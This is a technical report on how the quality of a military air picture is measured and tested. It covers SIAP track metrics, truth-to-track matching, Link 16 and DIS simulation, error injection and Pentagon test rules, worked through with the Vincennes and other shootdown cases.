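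The Army planned to use the live flights to check its simulations. According to Breaking Defense (2020), nobody can run as many live tests as simulated ones, but simulated results become more believable when live data match the model. This check works only for the conditions the Army has flown. A model that correctly predicts how a cruise missile in the mountains appears to two radars may still be wrong about a friendly jet crossing an airliner's path.

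Testers could also feed live data into the simulation. If the Army kept recordings of each radar's reports from the 2016 single-target flight, it could replay them through every new version of IBCS and count the false tracks. The Navy could do the same with recordings from a ship in a surface duct, a source of error that its engineers left out of the Plant.

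## Measuring a faulty air picture

Linked test sites like the Navy's can record every track that each unit holds. Engineers must turn these recordings into scores to tell whether one software version is better than the last. The Army's 2016 finding that workstations showed several false tracks is of little use for comparison with the next version. The US armed forces developed a common set of scores through the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) program. These scores reflect most of the track faults described so far, but not the reuse of a track number, which Captain Rogers blamed for the loss of Flight 655.

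### The Single Integrated Air Picture program

The program aimed for every unit to hold the same tracks, with exactly one for each aircraft. According to *RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, a Pentagon budget document, the council that approves the services' joint requirements backed the program's engineering task force in March 2000, and the Under Secretary of Defense chartered it that October.

That same year, Masinsin argued for the idea in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*. The table gives all his grades for the ASCIET 99 exercise. Red meant significant harm to the mission, yellow minor harm, and green no harm that mattered.

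| Property | What the evaluators looked for | Masinsin's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The display holds at least one track on each aircraft formation. | Yellow |
| Clarity | The display has no dual tracks. | Red |
| Continuity of identification | A track keeps its identity while the aircraft is in the area. | Red |
| Commonality | All systems show the track in the same place with the same identity at the same time. | Yellow to green or yellow to red, depending on whether the aircraft were over land or water |

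The evaluators scored formations rather than single aircraft, so one track for a formation of four jets counted as complete. The yellow grade for completeness may therefore hide merged tracks.

The program's officers blamed differences between the services' systems. In *Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap*, Dutchyshyn (2005) listed the "Deadly Sins" behind bad air pictures, including the lack of a common time standard, navigation problems, poor tracking and inaccurate track quality values. In *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, Fairbairn (2006) added that contractors interpreted ambiguous written specifications differently, and that the resulting dual tracks, swaps and merged tracks could lead forces to shoot at their own side.

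The program's solution was a joint software model that the services would build into their own systems. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) included money to add the model to Aegis as the Navy modernized its destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) showed $52.5 million for fiscal 2010 and nothing from 2011 on, for a total of $362.3 million. Funding for the *Joint SIAP Program Executive Office* also stopped after 2010, and an Air Force budget line, *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, shrank to $1.8 million in 2011 and then disappeared. The reason is not clear from these figures. The measures remained in use after the program ended.

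### Matching tracks to aircraft

Before anyone can count errors, scoring software has to match each track to the aircraft it represents, if any. Silbert's *A Robust Method for Computing Truth-to-Track Assignments* compares three ways of doing this.

The simplest way to match tracks to aircraft is to assign each track to the nearest aircraft within a gate, and to call the track false if the gate is empty. This understates the tracker's error, because a track that has drifted away from its own aircraft toward another is scored by its distance to the other aircraft if that is closer.

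A more common method considers all the tracks and aircraft together and finds the pairing with the lowest total penalty, usually based on distance, with at most one track per aircraft. Testers have to invent a penalty for leaving a track or an aircraft unmatched, and one false track can make the whole pairing wrong. In Silbert's example, three aircraft fly near each other. The system holds correct tracks on A and B, none on C, and a false track near A. The method pairs the false track with A, A's track with B, and B's track with C. All three pairs are wrong, yet the score would show every aircraft tracked and no false tracks.

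Silbert prefers to match tracks to aircraft by the source of their radar reports. In a simulation, testers know which aircraft produced each report, so the scoring software can assign a track to the aircraft that supplied most of its reports. If the software counts reports over the track's whole history, it will keep assigning a swapped track to the old aircraft until the new one has supplied more reports. Counting only recent reports catches swaps sooner. With live data, testers have to estimate which aircraft each report came from.

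Testers must also decide whether an aircraft's assigned track may change over time. Dietrich describes four policies from Drummond's 1999 classification. A scorer can match tracks afresh each time, forbid changes, allow only sequences of non-overlapping tracks for each aircraft, or penalize changes. A scorer that forbids changes cannot detect a track swap. Dietrich matches afresh, but he counts a swap only if the aircraft had kept its previous track for three consecutive scoring times.

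### Completeness, ambiguity and false tracks

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight attributes of an air picture. The simplest formulas need four counts, which the scorer takes for one unit at one moment:

- J, the number of aircraft present
- J_T, the number of aircraft with at least one track
- N, the number of tracks the unit holds
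- N_A, the number of those tracks that match an aircraft

Completeness is C = J_T / J. Ambiguity, the number of tracks per tracked aircraft, is A = N_A / J_T. The share of false tracks, which the task force calls spurious, is S = (N − N_A) / N. A perfect picture has C = 1, A = 1 and S = 0.

Suppose ten aircraft are in the air. A ship holds eleven tracks on nine of them, no track on the tenth, and one track that matches nothing. Then

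C = 9/10 = 0.90,
A = 11/9 = 1.22,
S = 1/12 = 0.08.

The ambiguity score does not distinguish two aircraft with two tracks each from one aircraft with three. It also depends on how the scorer matched the tracks. If the scorer allows only one track per aircraft and counts the extra tracks as false, the same recording gives A = 1.00 and S = 3/12 = 0.25. An engineer might then look for clutter when the fault was in correlation.

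The gate has a similar effect. By Iran's account, a heading error moved Flight 752 about 16 kilometers on the missile crew's display. With a 5-kilometer gate, the scorer would record one missed aircraft and one false track. Without a gate, it would record one tracked aircraft with a 16-kilometer error.

To score a whole test, the task force adds up the numerators and denominators separately over all units and moments, then divides. In its worked table for ambiguity, the totals are 34 tracks on 27 tracked objects, for an overall score of 1.26. This method gives more weight to busy periods. Suppose two aircraft have two tracks each for ten minutes, then 20 aircraft have 22 tracks for the next ten. The plain average of the two scores, 2.0 and 1.1, is 1.55, but the weighted score is 26/22, or 1.18. The weighting keeps long quiet periods from dominating the result, but it also means that errors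 count for little when only two aircraft are in the sky.

Live exercises are harder to score. If airliners without test instruments cross the area, evaluators cannot always tell whether an unmatched track represents an airliner or no real object. They can still estimate most of the other measures by comparing units with one another.

Formations also make completeness harder to measure, because link rules let one track represent several aircraft and include a count of them. A single track on four jets gives a completeness of 0.25 if each jet needs its own track, and 1.0 if the track counts for all four. The task force intended to accept such tracks but had not worked out the details as of 2003.

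### Position error and continuity

Kinematic accuracy is the root mean square of the errors over all matched tracks. For position,

PA = √[ Σ (x² + y² + w z²) / N_A ],

where x, y and z are the track's errors to the east, to the north and in altitude. The weight w reduces the effect of altitude for radars that measure it poorly. According to the task force, every assessment at the time set w to either one or zero for all units. With w at zero, a track 10,000 feet too low scores as perfectly accurate.

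Velocity accuracy applies the same formula to velocity errors, so an error that reverses the direction of climb gets no extra weight. In the earlier example of a display that switches altitude sources, an airliner climbing at 1,570 feet per minute appears to descend at 6,700. That error is about 82 knots, and it gets the same score as showing the airliner flying 82 knots too fast.

Two measures cover continuity. The rate of track number changes is

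R = Σ (N_U − 1) / Σ T_T,

where N_U is the smallest set of track numbers that covers the time an aircraft was tracked, and T_T is that time. The longest track segment is

L_S = Σ T_L / Σ T,

where T_L is the longest unbroken time an aircraft kept one number, and T is its total time in the area.

Suppose the ten aircraft in the example stay for 20 minutes. Nine have tracks throughout, and one of those tracks changes its number after 12 minutes. The rate of number changes is one in 180 minutes of tracking, or 0.33 per hour. The longest-segment score is (8 × 20 + 12) / 200 = 0.86. It cannot exceed the completeness, which is 0.90.

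Using the smallest set of numbers keeps the matching software from inflating the rate. When two aircraft fly close together, the software may switch its assignments back and forth many times, but each aircraft still has only two numbers. But two aircraft that really swap numbers five times also get the same score as two that swap once.

### Identity and agreement between units

Each tracked aircraft falls into one of four identity states. It is correct if at least one of its tracks has the right identity and none has a wrong one, and incorrect if the reverse is true. It is ambiguous if its tracks include both right and wrong identities, and not identified if all of them are unknown or still pending. The measures are

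identity completeness = (J_T − J_U) / J_T,
identity correctness = J_C / J_T,
identity ambiguity = J_A / J_T,

where J_U, J_C and J_A are the numbers of aircraft in the "not identified", "correct" and "ambiguous" states. If six of the nine tracked aircraft are correct, two are not identified and one is ambiguous, the scores are 0.78, 0.67 and 0.11.

The cruiser Gettysburg was tracking the F/A-18s it fired on as unknown, so they would have counted as "not identified". They would have lowered identity completeness but would not have counted as incorrect identities. The harm came from what the crew assumed about an unknown aircraft, which these formulas do not measure.

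Testers calculate identity scores separately for friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft. The Pentagon's requirements set a different minimum for each group, but the task force's public text replaces the percentages with letters. Friendly aircraft had the highest minimum, because identifying them was technically easiest and would prevent fratricide. Neutral aircraft, which include airliners, had the lowest, because they might be the hardest to identify. A system could therefore meet its requirements while failing to identify a larger share of airliners than of fighters.

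Commonality measures agreement between units:

CM = N_C / N_S.

N_S is the number of matched tracks that at least one unit holds. N_C is the number that every unit holds with the same track number, the same identity and nearly the same position. By default, positions could differ by a few minutes of latitude and longitude and by 20,000 feet of altitude, so two ships that placed Flight 655 at 7,800 and 13,500 feet would have counted as agreeing on its altitude.

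The commonality score usually falls as more units join. Suppose five ships should hold ten tracks, and each ship is missing a different one. Only five tracks are common to all, so commonality is 0.50, although any two ships share eight of the ten. The task force suggested comparing units in pairs to find out whether one unit is causing most of the disagreement.

### The open-source version

Free software can now calculate most of these measures. Stone Soup is an open-source library for building and testing trackers. Its *Source code for stonesoup.metricgenerator.tracktotruthmetrics* follows a 2001 report from the same program and differs from the 2003 definitions in several ways.

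| | 2003 definitions | Stone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Picture scored | Each unit's, then an average | One combined picture |
| Position error | Root mean square | Mean |
| Aircraft with one correct track and one unidentified track | Correct | Ambiguous |
| Continuity | Counts track numbers on a chosen network | Counts the separate tracks that the software matched to the aircraft |
| Commonality | Included | Not included |

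Suppose ten of eleven matched tracks are off by 0.3 nautical miles and one is off by 3. The root mean square error is 0.95 nautical miles, but the mean error is 0.55. The root mean square is more sensitive to a single bad track, so it is better for finding rare faults.

The metrics also differ between software versions. Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics*, the documentation for version 1.0, defines the longest track segment as a time in seconds, while version 1.3 gives a proportion. For the recording in the example above, the two versions would report 10,320 and 0.86. Testers should therefore publish the version number and the matching method with their scores.

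The lack of a commonality measure matters most for linked units. Testers can partly make up for it in Stone Soup by loading a second unit's tracks in place of ground truth to see how far the two units' tracks differ.

### Scoring the Vincennes sequence

The Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for about seven minutes. For the last six, the flight had its second track number, and during that time its first number, 4474, passed to a distant military aircraft. Suppose a one-hour test includes this sequence and 20 other aircraft that the ship tracks perfectly for the whole hour. One of those 20 receives the reused number.

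| Measure | Flight 655 alone | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False-track share | 0 | 0 |
| Position error | Only the radar's normal error | Only the radar's normal error |
| Number changes | One in 7 minutes | One in about 20 hours of tracking |
| Longest track segment | 0.86 | 0.999 |

These scores assume that the Vincennes immediately merged its own track with the one from USS Sides. The change of track number noticeably affects the score for the airliner alone but has almost no effect on the average for the whole test.

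The reuse of 4474 does not affect any of the scores. The second aircraft has only one number throughout, so its continuity is perfect, and if every linked unit adopts the same numbers, commonality is 100%. None of the formulas counts how many aircraft a number has referred to. The task force decided against a separate measure of timeliness, reasoning that late data would reduce the other scores. A late position report does become a position error. But an operator who is still using an old number causes no error in the system's tracks, and the task force scores only the data that the system holds for display.

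For the same reason, the false altitudes that the Vincennes crew called out would not count, but the label "unknown, assumed enemy" might. The task force leaves the definition of a correct label to the scenario and the force commander. If they treat this label as unknown, the airliner counts as unidentified. If they treat it as suspect, the airliner counts as incorrectly identified. Suppose they treat it as suspect and the test includes four other airliners, all correctly identified for the full hour. Identity correctness for neutral aircraft is then 240 of 247 aircraft-minutes, or 97%, because the airliner stops counting toward the average once a missile destroys it.

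### Averages and decisions

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force placed its attributes between measures of how well equipment works, such as message delays, and measures of combat results, such as fratricide and the number of enemy missiles that get through. Simulations would then show how much a better air picture improved those results. In 2003, some of this analysis was under way and some was still being planned.

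Dietrich proposed separate scores for aircraft that turn sharply, by roughly 40 degrees or more within ten seconds, and for aircraft less than 100 meters apart. This keeps good tracking of aircraft in steady flight from hiding poor results in these situations. Neither score would have covered Flight 655, which was climbing steadily and was nowhere near the other aircraft.

Testers could add measures tied to particular decisions:

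| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Time to reuse | The shortest time between dropping a track number and giving it to another aircraft |
| Wrong-aircraft queries | How often an operator enters a number and gets data on an aircraft other than the one intended |
| Picture at the decision | Whether the target's identity, altitude trend and number were right in the minute before someone chose to fire |
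| Worst aircraft | The lowest score of any single aircraft in the test |

The best argument against relying on such measures is that they make systems hard to compare. Ambiguity means the same thing for a cruiser and a Patriot battalion, but a decision to fire depends on the rules of engagement, the crew and the system's mode. Dietrich points out that tracking errors can come from the sensors as well as the correlation software. If two programs process identical scenarios, testers can attribute the difference in their scores to the software. If a crew made the decisions, testers would also have to allow for differences between people.

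Measuring rare errors also requires many runs. Suppose one system picks the wrong aircraft in one run out of 200 and another in one out of 100. Testers would need about 4,700 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With real equipment and a seven-minute scenario, those runs would take 23 days of nonstop testing per system. A difference in ambiguity can show up much sooner, because every aircraft contributes to the score at every moment.

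These are good reasons to keep the general measures for choosing between software versions, but weaker reasons to accept a dangerous error because the average is good. A test can treat some errors as failures whatever the average. For example, testers could fail any run in which a track number moves to another aircraft within ten minutes, without needing thousands of runs to estimate how often that happens.

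A decision measure that leaves out the crew can also be comparable across systems. Testers can apply one fixed engagement rule to the recorded tracks and to ground truth, then count the aircraft that the rule selects in only one case. To catch the Vincennes fault, the rule has to store its target by track number and look the number up again before firing, as an operator or a stored order might. A rule that follows the airliner's position would miss the reassignment of its track number to a second aircraft.

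## What scenario generators feed to the system under test

Scores for completeness, ambiguity and continuity reveal errors only if the test data can cause them. A scenario generator holds the ground truth, and the software between it and the system under test determines how closely the system's input matches that truth. Some setups simulate radar position errors and lost data-link messages. Others convert each true position directly into a track report.

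### From a simulated aircraft to a Link 16 message

In large tests, many computers, often at several sites, each simulate some of the aircraft. Most military tests connect these computers through one of two standards. Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) defines the messages that each computer broadcasts to the others (IEEE, 2012). The High Level Architecture (HLA) instead lets participants agree on a shared data model for their simulations.

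In DIS, the computer that simulates an airliner broadcasts the airliner's state, including its location, velocity and orientation, according to *Extensible 3D (X3D)*, a guide to a graphics format that can read DIS messages. Between messages, the other computers extrapolate the airliner's path. The sender transmits a correction when its simulation differs from the extrapolation by more than a set distance, typically one meter. Every computer in the test therefore has a nearly perfect position for every aircraft.

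A combat system cannot use these messages, because in service it receives radar data and link messages. Testers put a gateway in between. The simplest design handles an airliner in five steps:

1. The gateway reads the airliner's state and converts its position to latitude, longitude and altitude.
2. It assigns the airliner a track number and keeps that number for the whole run.
3. It fills in an identity and a track quality, either from the scenario or from fixed settings.
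4. It packs these values into the binary words of a Link 16 air track message.
5. It wraps the words in a DIS message that represents a radio transmission, and sends it to the system under test.

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization wrote a standard, SISO-STD-002, for the fifth step. *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)* (Sorroche, 2005) describes a draft of it. At the time, there were five mutually incompatible ways of simulating Link 16. The standard kept the existing DIS messages and put the Link 16 data in their variable-length fields.

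The standard does not specify how an aircraft becomes a track, and programming toolkits do not necessarily help. MAK's *Link-16 Helper Classes Example* covers a toolkit that fills in the wrapper but has no structures for the Link 16 words inside it. Each gateway's developers therefore decide how to choose track numbers, identities and qualities.

The simplest scenario generator produces one track per aircraft because it starts from a list of the aircraft in the scenario and has nothing to correlate. It sends each aircraft's true height as its altitude, so the difference between radar and Mode C altitudes disappears. A dual track appears only if testers write extra code to create one or accidentally run two gateways that report the same aircraft.

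Some tests leave out link messages. *Improving Tactical Data Link Simulation Standards To Better Support LVC Exercises* (Svensson, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2018) describes a Swedish center that trains fighter pilots in ten linked simulators. When the center connected to sites abroad, it seldom simulated data links, because Link 16 was classified or the other sites' software was incompatible. Instead, it sent the link information "as plain entity state information", so the receiving simulators got true positions where a real link would have supplied estimates. In a 2016 demonstration with the US Air Force, the center did use filtered, declassified Link 16 messages.

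Supplying a better picture than any real data link could provide is a reasonable shortcut for training pilots to fly as a team, but not for testing an automated engagement rule. The shortcut was probably common. Svensson and colleagues found that very few commercial programs for generating simulated forces supported data links, partly because access to the Link 16 specifications is restricted.

### Five levels of link simulation

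SISO-STD-002 lets testers choose how closely to imitate the Link 16 radio. Sorroche lists five levels:

| Level | What the simulation adds | Track faults it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Message content only, with no limit on data rate | None |
| 1 | A limit on how much data the link carries | Late updates when there are many tracks |
| 2 | A specific time slot for each message | Lost reports when two units transmit in the same slot |
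| 3 | Separate networks and encryption keys | Missing reports from units on another network or key |
| 4 | Clocks and the procedure for joining the network | Dropouts when a unit loses synchronization |

The limit at level 1 can slow track updates considerably. Link 16 carries at most 1,536 data words per second in the standard's normal mode. If testers give a tenth of that to air tracks and each report takes three words, the link carries about 51 reports per second. In a scenario with 600 tracks, each track then gets an update about every 12 seconds. At level 0, all 600 tracks could update at once.

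A detailed simulator may skip part of the procedure for joining a network if the unit that sets the network's time is simulated at a low level of detail. Testers who want to study dropouts therefore need to check the level of detail of every participant.

Delays in the test's own network can also look like link faults. Sorroche's draft requires receivers to hold messages for a set time so that they all process each slot together. If that time is too short, a slow connection between test sites may make a report arrive late. Testers should log network delays separately from link delays, or they may blame the combat system for a problem in their own equipment.

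Even level 4 simulates only the radio. It can delay a message, but the track inside is as accurate as the sender made it, and a simple gateway sends ground truth. To produce tracks with errors, testers also need a model of how radars and trackers make mistakes.

### Which errors the tools include

ACES, the Johns Hopkins simulation, has such a model, and users can build one with the Stone Soup library. Hiles, Matoušek and colleagues (2025) published an example in *Stone Soup* with three simulated radars. The table compares both with the simplest gateway.

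| Error | Simple gateway | ACES in 2002 | Stone Soup, as Hiles and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | None | A new random error for each measurement | A new random error for each measurement |
| Registration error | None | Fixed offsets, drawn at the start of each run | None, because the tracker has the radars' exact positions |
| Correlation | Not needed | Compares each unit's tracks with those on the link | Compares radar measurements with one set of tracks |
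| Track numbers | One permanent number per aircraft | Follow Link 16 rules | No link numbers |
| Link delay | Depends on the chosen level | Yes | No link |
| Link loss | Depends on the chosen level | None | No link |
| Altitude error | None | From radar errors | From radar errors |

None of the three includes the pressure errors in a transponder's altitude. Stone Soup has few defaults because users assemble each scenario from components in a script, and it gives no warning when they leave out an error.

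ACES calculates link delay without simulating every time slot. According to McDonald and colleagues, it calculates how long a reporting group needs for every unit to transmit at least once, then delivers all the group's reports together at the end of that period. For example, if the group for air tracks has every eighth slot, it can transmit every 62.5 milliseconds, and if every unit gets a turn within 16 transmissions, the reports arrive once per second. ACES can also run with almost no delay and unlimited data, so analysts can compare the two cases to see how much the link's delay and data limits hurt the defenders.

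AFSIM, a US Air Force framework for simulating missions, has many of the necessary parts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's public handout, *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), lists tracking, correlation and fusion algorithms, and says the framework "allows fog of war representation". But *Modeling the Operational Value of Data Fusion on ASW and Other Missions* (Miller, Blais and Green, 2020) advised a Navy aviation office that, to model one system's fusion faithfully in AFSIM, it would have to design, build and validate the model itself.

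Modeling uncertainty in AFSIM also takes deliberate effort. *Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios* (Tryhorn, 2021), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, introduces an additional tool that adds adjustable errors to AFSIM's sensors and communications. Position errors changed how often the simulated missions succeeded, so studies that omit such errors may overestimate how well a plan would work. EADSIM, the US Army's simulation of air and missile defense, is available only to approved users, so outsiders cannot easily check which errors it includes by default.

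Miller and colleagues recommended a quicker method for the Navy's immediate needs, using another program, the Naval Simulation System. Analysts would represent the whole fusion system as one "super" sensor with a high chance of detecting and identifying contacts at long range. They could vary that chance to estimate what better fusion is worth. But a super sensor never has two tracks to compare, so it cannot produce a dual track or a swap. Analysts can therefore use this method to help decide whether to buy a fusion system, but not to find out how that system fails. Miller and colleagues also found that Navy stakeholders often assumed fusion between networked units was easy, or ignored it.

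AGI's *Realistic Radar-Generated Tracks in STK* (2017) explains that the company's commercial STK software calculated a radar's performance from its design and the target's reflectivity. Customers had asked for realistic tracks, so an AGI engineer planned a separate application to add errors in bearing, elevation and range.

MathWorks, a software company, documents a simulated radar that reports each aircraft relative to the radar's own position and orientation. A simulated navigation unit converts these reports to common coordinates so that a tracker can combine several radars. Testers can easily add a registration error by giving the navigation unit a wrong heading, which rotates every report from that radar by the same angle. Iran said the missile vehicle that shot down Flight 752 had this kind of heading error.

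Other tools work directly on the data link. Curtiss-Wright sells a network simulator that supports protocols including Link 11, Link 16 and DIS. In promotional material for the company's ground system, a US Air Force major says that users can "initiate pseudo tracks or put threats out on the link" after a little training. An operator can create a false track this way within minutes, without a radar or tracker producing it.

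The US Air Force's AWSIM simulation starts earlier in the process. According to *Air Warfare Simulation (AWSIM) Synthetic Tracking Overview*, it can generate reports like those of certain ground-based surveillance radars, which real tracking and correlation software can then process. Testers can add inconsistencies between the reports to see whether the software still matches them correctly. Of the tools described here, this is the most direct way to test a fielded correlator without flying aircraft.

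### Recorded flights as ground truth

Hiles and colleagues wanted realistic traffic, so they used recorded flights over Great Britain as ground truth, taken from a public network that collects airliners' ADS-B broadcasts. They simulated radars at Manchester and Heathrow airports and a third on an aircraft between them. Each could detect aircraft up to 111 kilometers away, and together they covered 84 aircraft.

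The measurement errors were chosen to resemble those of a common American airport radar: 100 meters in range, and 0.75 and 2 degrees in the two angles. At maximum range, the angular errors correspond to about 1.5 and 3.9 kilometers, so almost all the position error comes from the angles. The tracker accepted a measurement if it fell within a scaled distance of 5 from a track's predicted position. With three measured quantities and errors of the assumed size, this gate rejects only about one correct measurement in 65,000.

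The researchers compared a standard method of estimating an aircraft's path with a newer one that needs more computation. On the recorded flights, the newer method was only slightly better, and neither assigned measurements to the wrong aircraft, which the researchers attributed to the distances between aircraft. In a second scenario, with ten invented aircraft in a small area, the standard method confused some that were close together.

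The second scenario is described as crowded airspace near an airport, but its aircraft turn at 20 degrees per second. At 200 meters per second, that is a turn of about 7 g, which a fighter can manage and an airliner cannot. So confusion occurred only in traffic unlike any airport's, not in the realistic traffic. Air-defense testers probably need something in between, such as recorded airliner traffic with a few simulated fighters crossing its routes.

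The radar model also limits what the test can find. All three radars feed one tracker, which has their exact positions. Because no separate units report tracks, the test cannot produce a dual track between units. If testers misaligned one radar by 1 degree, the tracker would still accept nearly all its measurements, because the offset is no larger than the usual errors, but the tracks would shift sideways. Another Stone Soup example is closer to two linked ships, because it gives each of two radars its own tracker and fuses the tracks afterward.

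Hiles and colleagues introduce the recorded-flight scenario as one with clutter, meaning false radar returns, but they conclude that they had not tested clutter. Testers who copy the method should also check which altitude they use as ground truth, because aircraft with ADS-B typically broadcast two, one from air pressure and one from satellites. If testers use the pressure altitude and simulate radar heights from it, the radar and the transponder will agree, and the test will leave out one of the errors that can make a climb look like a descent.

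### Where to inject an error

Testers can add an error at five points between the simulated aircraft and the operator. The earlier they add it, the more of the system has to respond.

| Where the error enters | Example | What the system still does itself | What the test bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True motion | Two jets fly in close formation | Tracking, correlation and reporting | The real radar |
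| Radar measurement | One radar's north is off by 1 degree | Tracking, correlation and reporting | The radar's signal processing |
| Track | A false track appears next to a real one | Correlation and reporting | The tracker |
| Link message | Another unit reuses a dropped track number | Handling of remote tracks | The sender's tracker and reporting rules |
| Display | The console shows an old altitude | Nothing that affects the error | All the software that produces tracks |

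Close formations make errors likely. They are the most natural way to produce merged tracks and swaps because the system makes the mistake itself, but these errors may not occur in a given run.

When testers write an error into link messages, it appears every time, but they learn little about the system's own correlation software. Suppose they send two reports for one airliner under different track numbers. Under the rules that McDonald and colleagues modeled, a ship's own track can correlate with only one link track, so the second number would stay on the display even if the correlator were perfect. The test shows how the crew handles a dual track, but not how often the ship would create one.

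Link messages can test the correlator if they contain the cause of an error instead of its result. For example, if testers shift every position that another ship reports by a constant amount, the receiving ship's correlator has to determine whether the shifted tracks match the ship's own. This works only if the receiving ship also gets radar data on the same aircraft, because otherwise its correlator has nothing to compare.

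Injecting causes is therefore better for measuring how often a system fails, while injecting results is better for studying what people do afterward. In the first section's example, a 1-degree offset separated the two tracks in about 89% of comparisons at 100 nautical miles. If testers used that offset with one comparison per run, about one crew in nine would see no dual track, and its time would be wasted. Testers can instead run the offset many times on the software alone, save a run in which the dual track appeared, and replay its tracks to every crew.

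A DIS message that announces a missile shot can name the target aircraft, but a false track corresponds to no aircraft, so a simple simulation would record that the missile hit nothing. In John Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the crew's missile went after a false track and its seeker found the jet. Reproducing this requires a simulated missile that searches the area with its own sensor and a scenario that includes the jet.

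Finally, testers should confirm that the true positions and identities of aircraft do not reach the system by another route. DIS messages include the side each aircraft belongs to, so if any part of the system under test reads them directly, it will have the correct identity for every track, whatever errors the testers have added elsewhere.

### Setting error rates from recordings

Test designers must still decide how large and how frequent the errors should be. Recorded and simulated data each help with part of that decision, as Gertz (2002) found when he evaluated air traffic control trackers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Runs on recorded data gave an overall, qualitative view of how the trackers handled real traffic. In simulated runs he had the ground truth, so he could measure each aspect of the trackers' performance in detail, including recovery from wrong correlations and the effect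 of sensor offsets.

To set the error values, testers need recordings of aircraft that carry precise position instruments. A radar's average error over a flight estimates its fixed offset, and the scatter around that average estimates its noise. Testers should keep the two separate, because averaging measurements reduces noise but not a fixed offset. Suppose a radar has an offset of 0.5 degrees and noise of 0.2 degrees. A tester who combines them gets 0.54 degrees and may enter that as random noise. A tracker that averages ten measurements would reduce such noise to 0.17 degrees, or 0.3 nautical miles at a range of 100 nautical miles. The real offset would still move the track by 0.87 nautical miles.

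The spread of offsets is also harder to estimate than the spread of noise. An exercise with six radars may produce 50,000 position reports but only six offsets, one per radar. If those six have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all such radars is 0.31 to 1.23 degrees. About one radar in 700 would be off by more than a degree at the lower value, and about four in ten at the higher. Testers should run the simulation at both ends of the range or collect offsets from many exercises.

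The recordings also have to supply both the lengths of link outages and their share of the time. USS Horne achieved 80% connectivity at best on Link 11. A tester could imitate that by dropping 20% of messages at random, but long outages would then be rare. If a unit reports every 12 seconds, the chance of losing five reports in a row, starting at any given one, is one in 3,125. A link that fails for one 12-minute stretch every hour also has 80% connectivity, but an airliner at 480 knots flies 96 nautical miles during each outage.

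Testers can check a simulation against data they did not use to set it up. For example, if they set the offsets and noise from position errors, they can compare the simulated number of dual tracks per hour with the number in recordings they kept aside. A match proves very little if they adjusted the offsets to produce it, and the simulation may then be inaccurate for different aircraft or radars.

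Changes in the simulation software can undo this work. Lance Call, an engineer at the simulation company CAE, and his colleagues described version 8 of Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) as the biggest change since the standard began. A gateway that moves to version 8 will need a new comparison with recorded data. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *IEEE Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) Protocol*, IEEE's 2013 guidance on checking DIS exercises sets out the data flow and reasoning for each step of verification and validation.

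### What Pentagon rules require

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and realistic testing to ensure that a weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts. After later changes, the software must go through regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. The directive's definition of a failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. These cover most of what went wrong aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg.

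DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. Aegis and Patriot appear to qualify in their automatic modes. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but the directive leaves testers to decide which track errors make a test realistic.

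In December 2024 the Pentagon issued more detailed manuals. Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and Manual 5000.102 covers the simulations used in operational tests. Testers have to verify that a simulation works as its designers intended, validate it against the real world, and get an official to accept it for a specific use. Acceptance for a specific use matters in air defense because a simulation that reproduces ballistic missiles well may not reproduce a friendly jet whose track broke while its ship's radar was restricted.

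In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees such tests, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. His AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department should clear obstacles to fielding AI quickly. Neither order removed the directive's requirement for realistic testing, but a smaller office has less time to check whether the errors in a simulation match those in the recordings.

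## A worked test that replays the Vincennes track faults

The Pentagon's rules call for realistic tests but leave testers to choose the track errors. One option is to inject the errors from a real case in sequence, as the test below does with the Vincennes. The test is only an illustration because its settings are round numbers, its two threat rules are much simpler than any fielded system, and its results come from arithmetic rather than from running combat software.

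### Flights and faults

An airliner starts 47 nautical miles from ship A and flies straight toward it at 360 knots, climbing at 1,800 feet per minute. After t seconds,

range = 47 − t/10 miles,
altitude = 900 + 30t feet.

A friendly jet flies at 450 knots, about 110 miles from ship A and 120 miles from the airliner. It stays at 12,000 feet for 240 seconds, then descends at 2,400 feet per minute. Ship B, 18 miles from ship A, also tracks the airliner and reports it over the data link. A third unit exists only as a series of link messages. All tracks update every four seconds.

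The test assumes that the jet was descending, because a reused track number does the most harm in that case. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents the descent as fact, but the US Department of Defense report gives only one altitude, which is not enough to confirm it. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the exchange of track numbers as one possible explanation for the crew's confusion.

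Each of the five faults has a start time, a size and a probability:

```
# fault              start   size                        chance
number_change        60 s    old number kept 0 s longer  p1
link_loss            120 s   lasts 28 s                  p2
number_reuse         240 s   new aircraft 110 miles off  p3
altitude_source      300 s   new source reads 550 ft low p4
range_as_altitude    356 s   1 mile shown as 1,000 ft    p5

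for each run:
    for each fault:
        on    = random() < chance
        start = start + random(-20 s, +20 s)
    if number_change is off: turn number_reuse off
    for t = 0 to 420 s, every 4 s:
        tracks = combat_system(truth(t) + noise, faults that are on)
        record the advice of both threat rules
```

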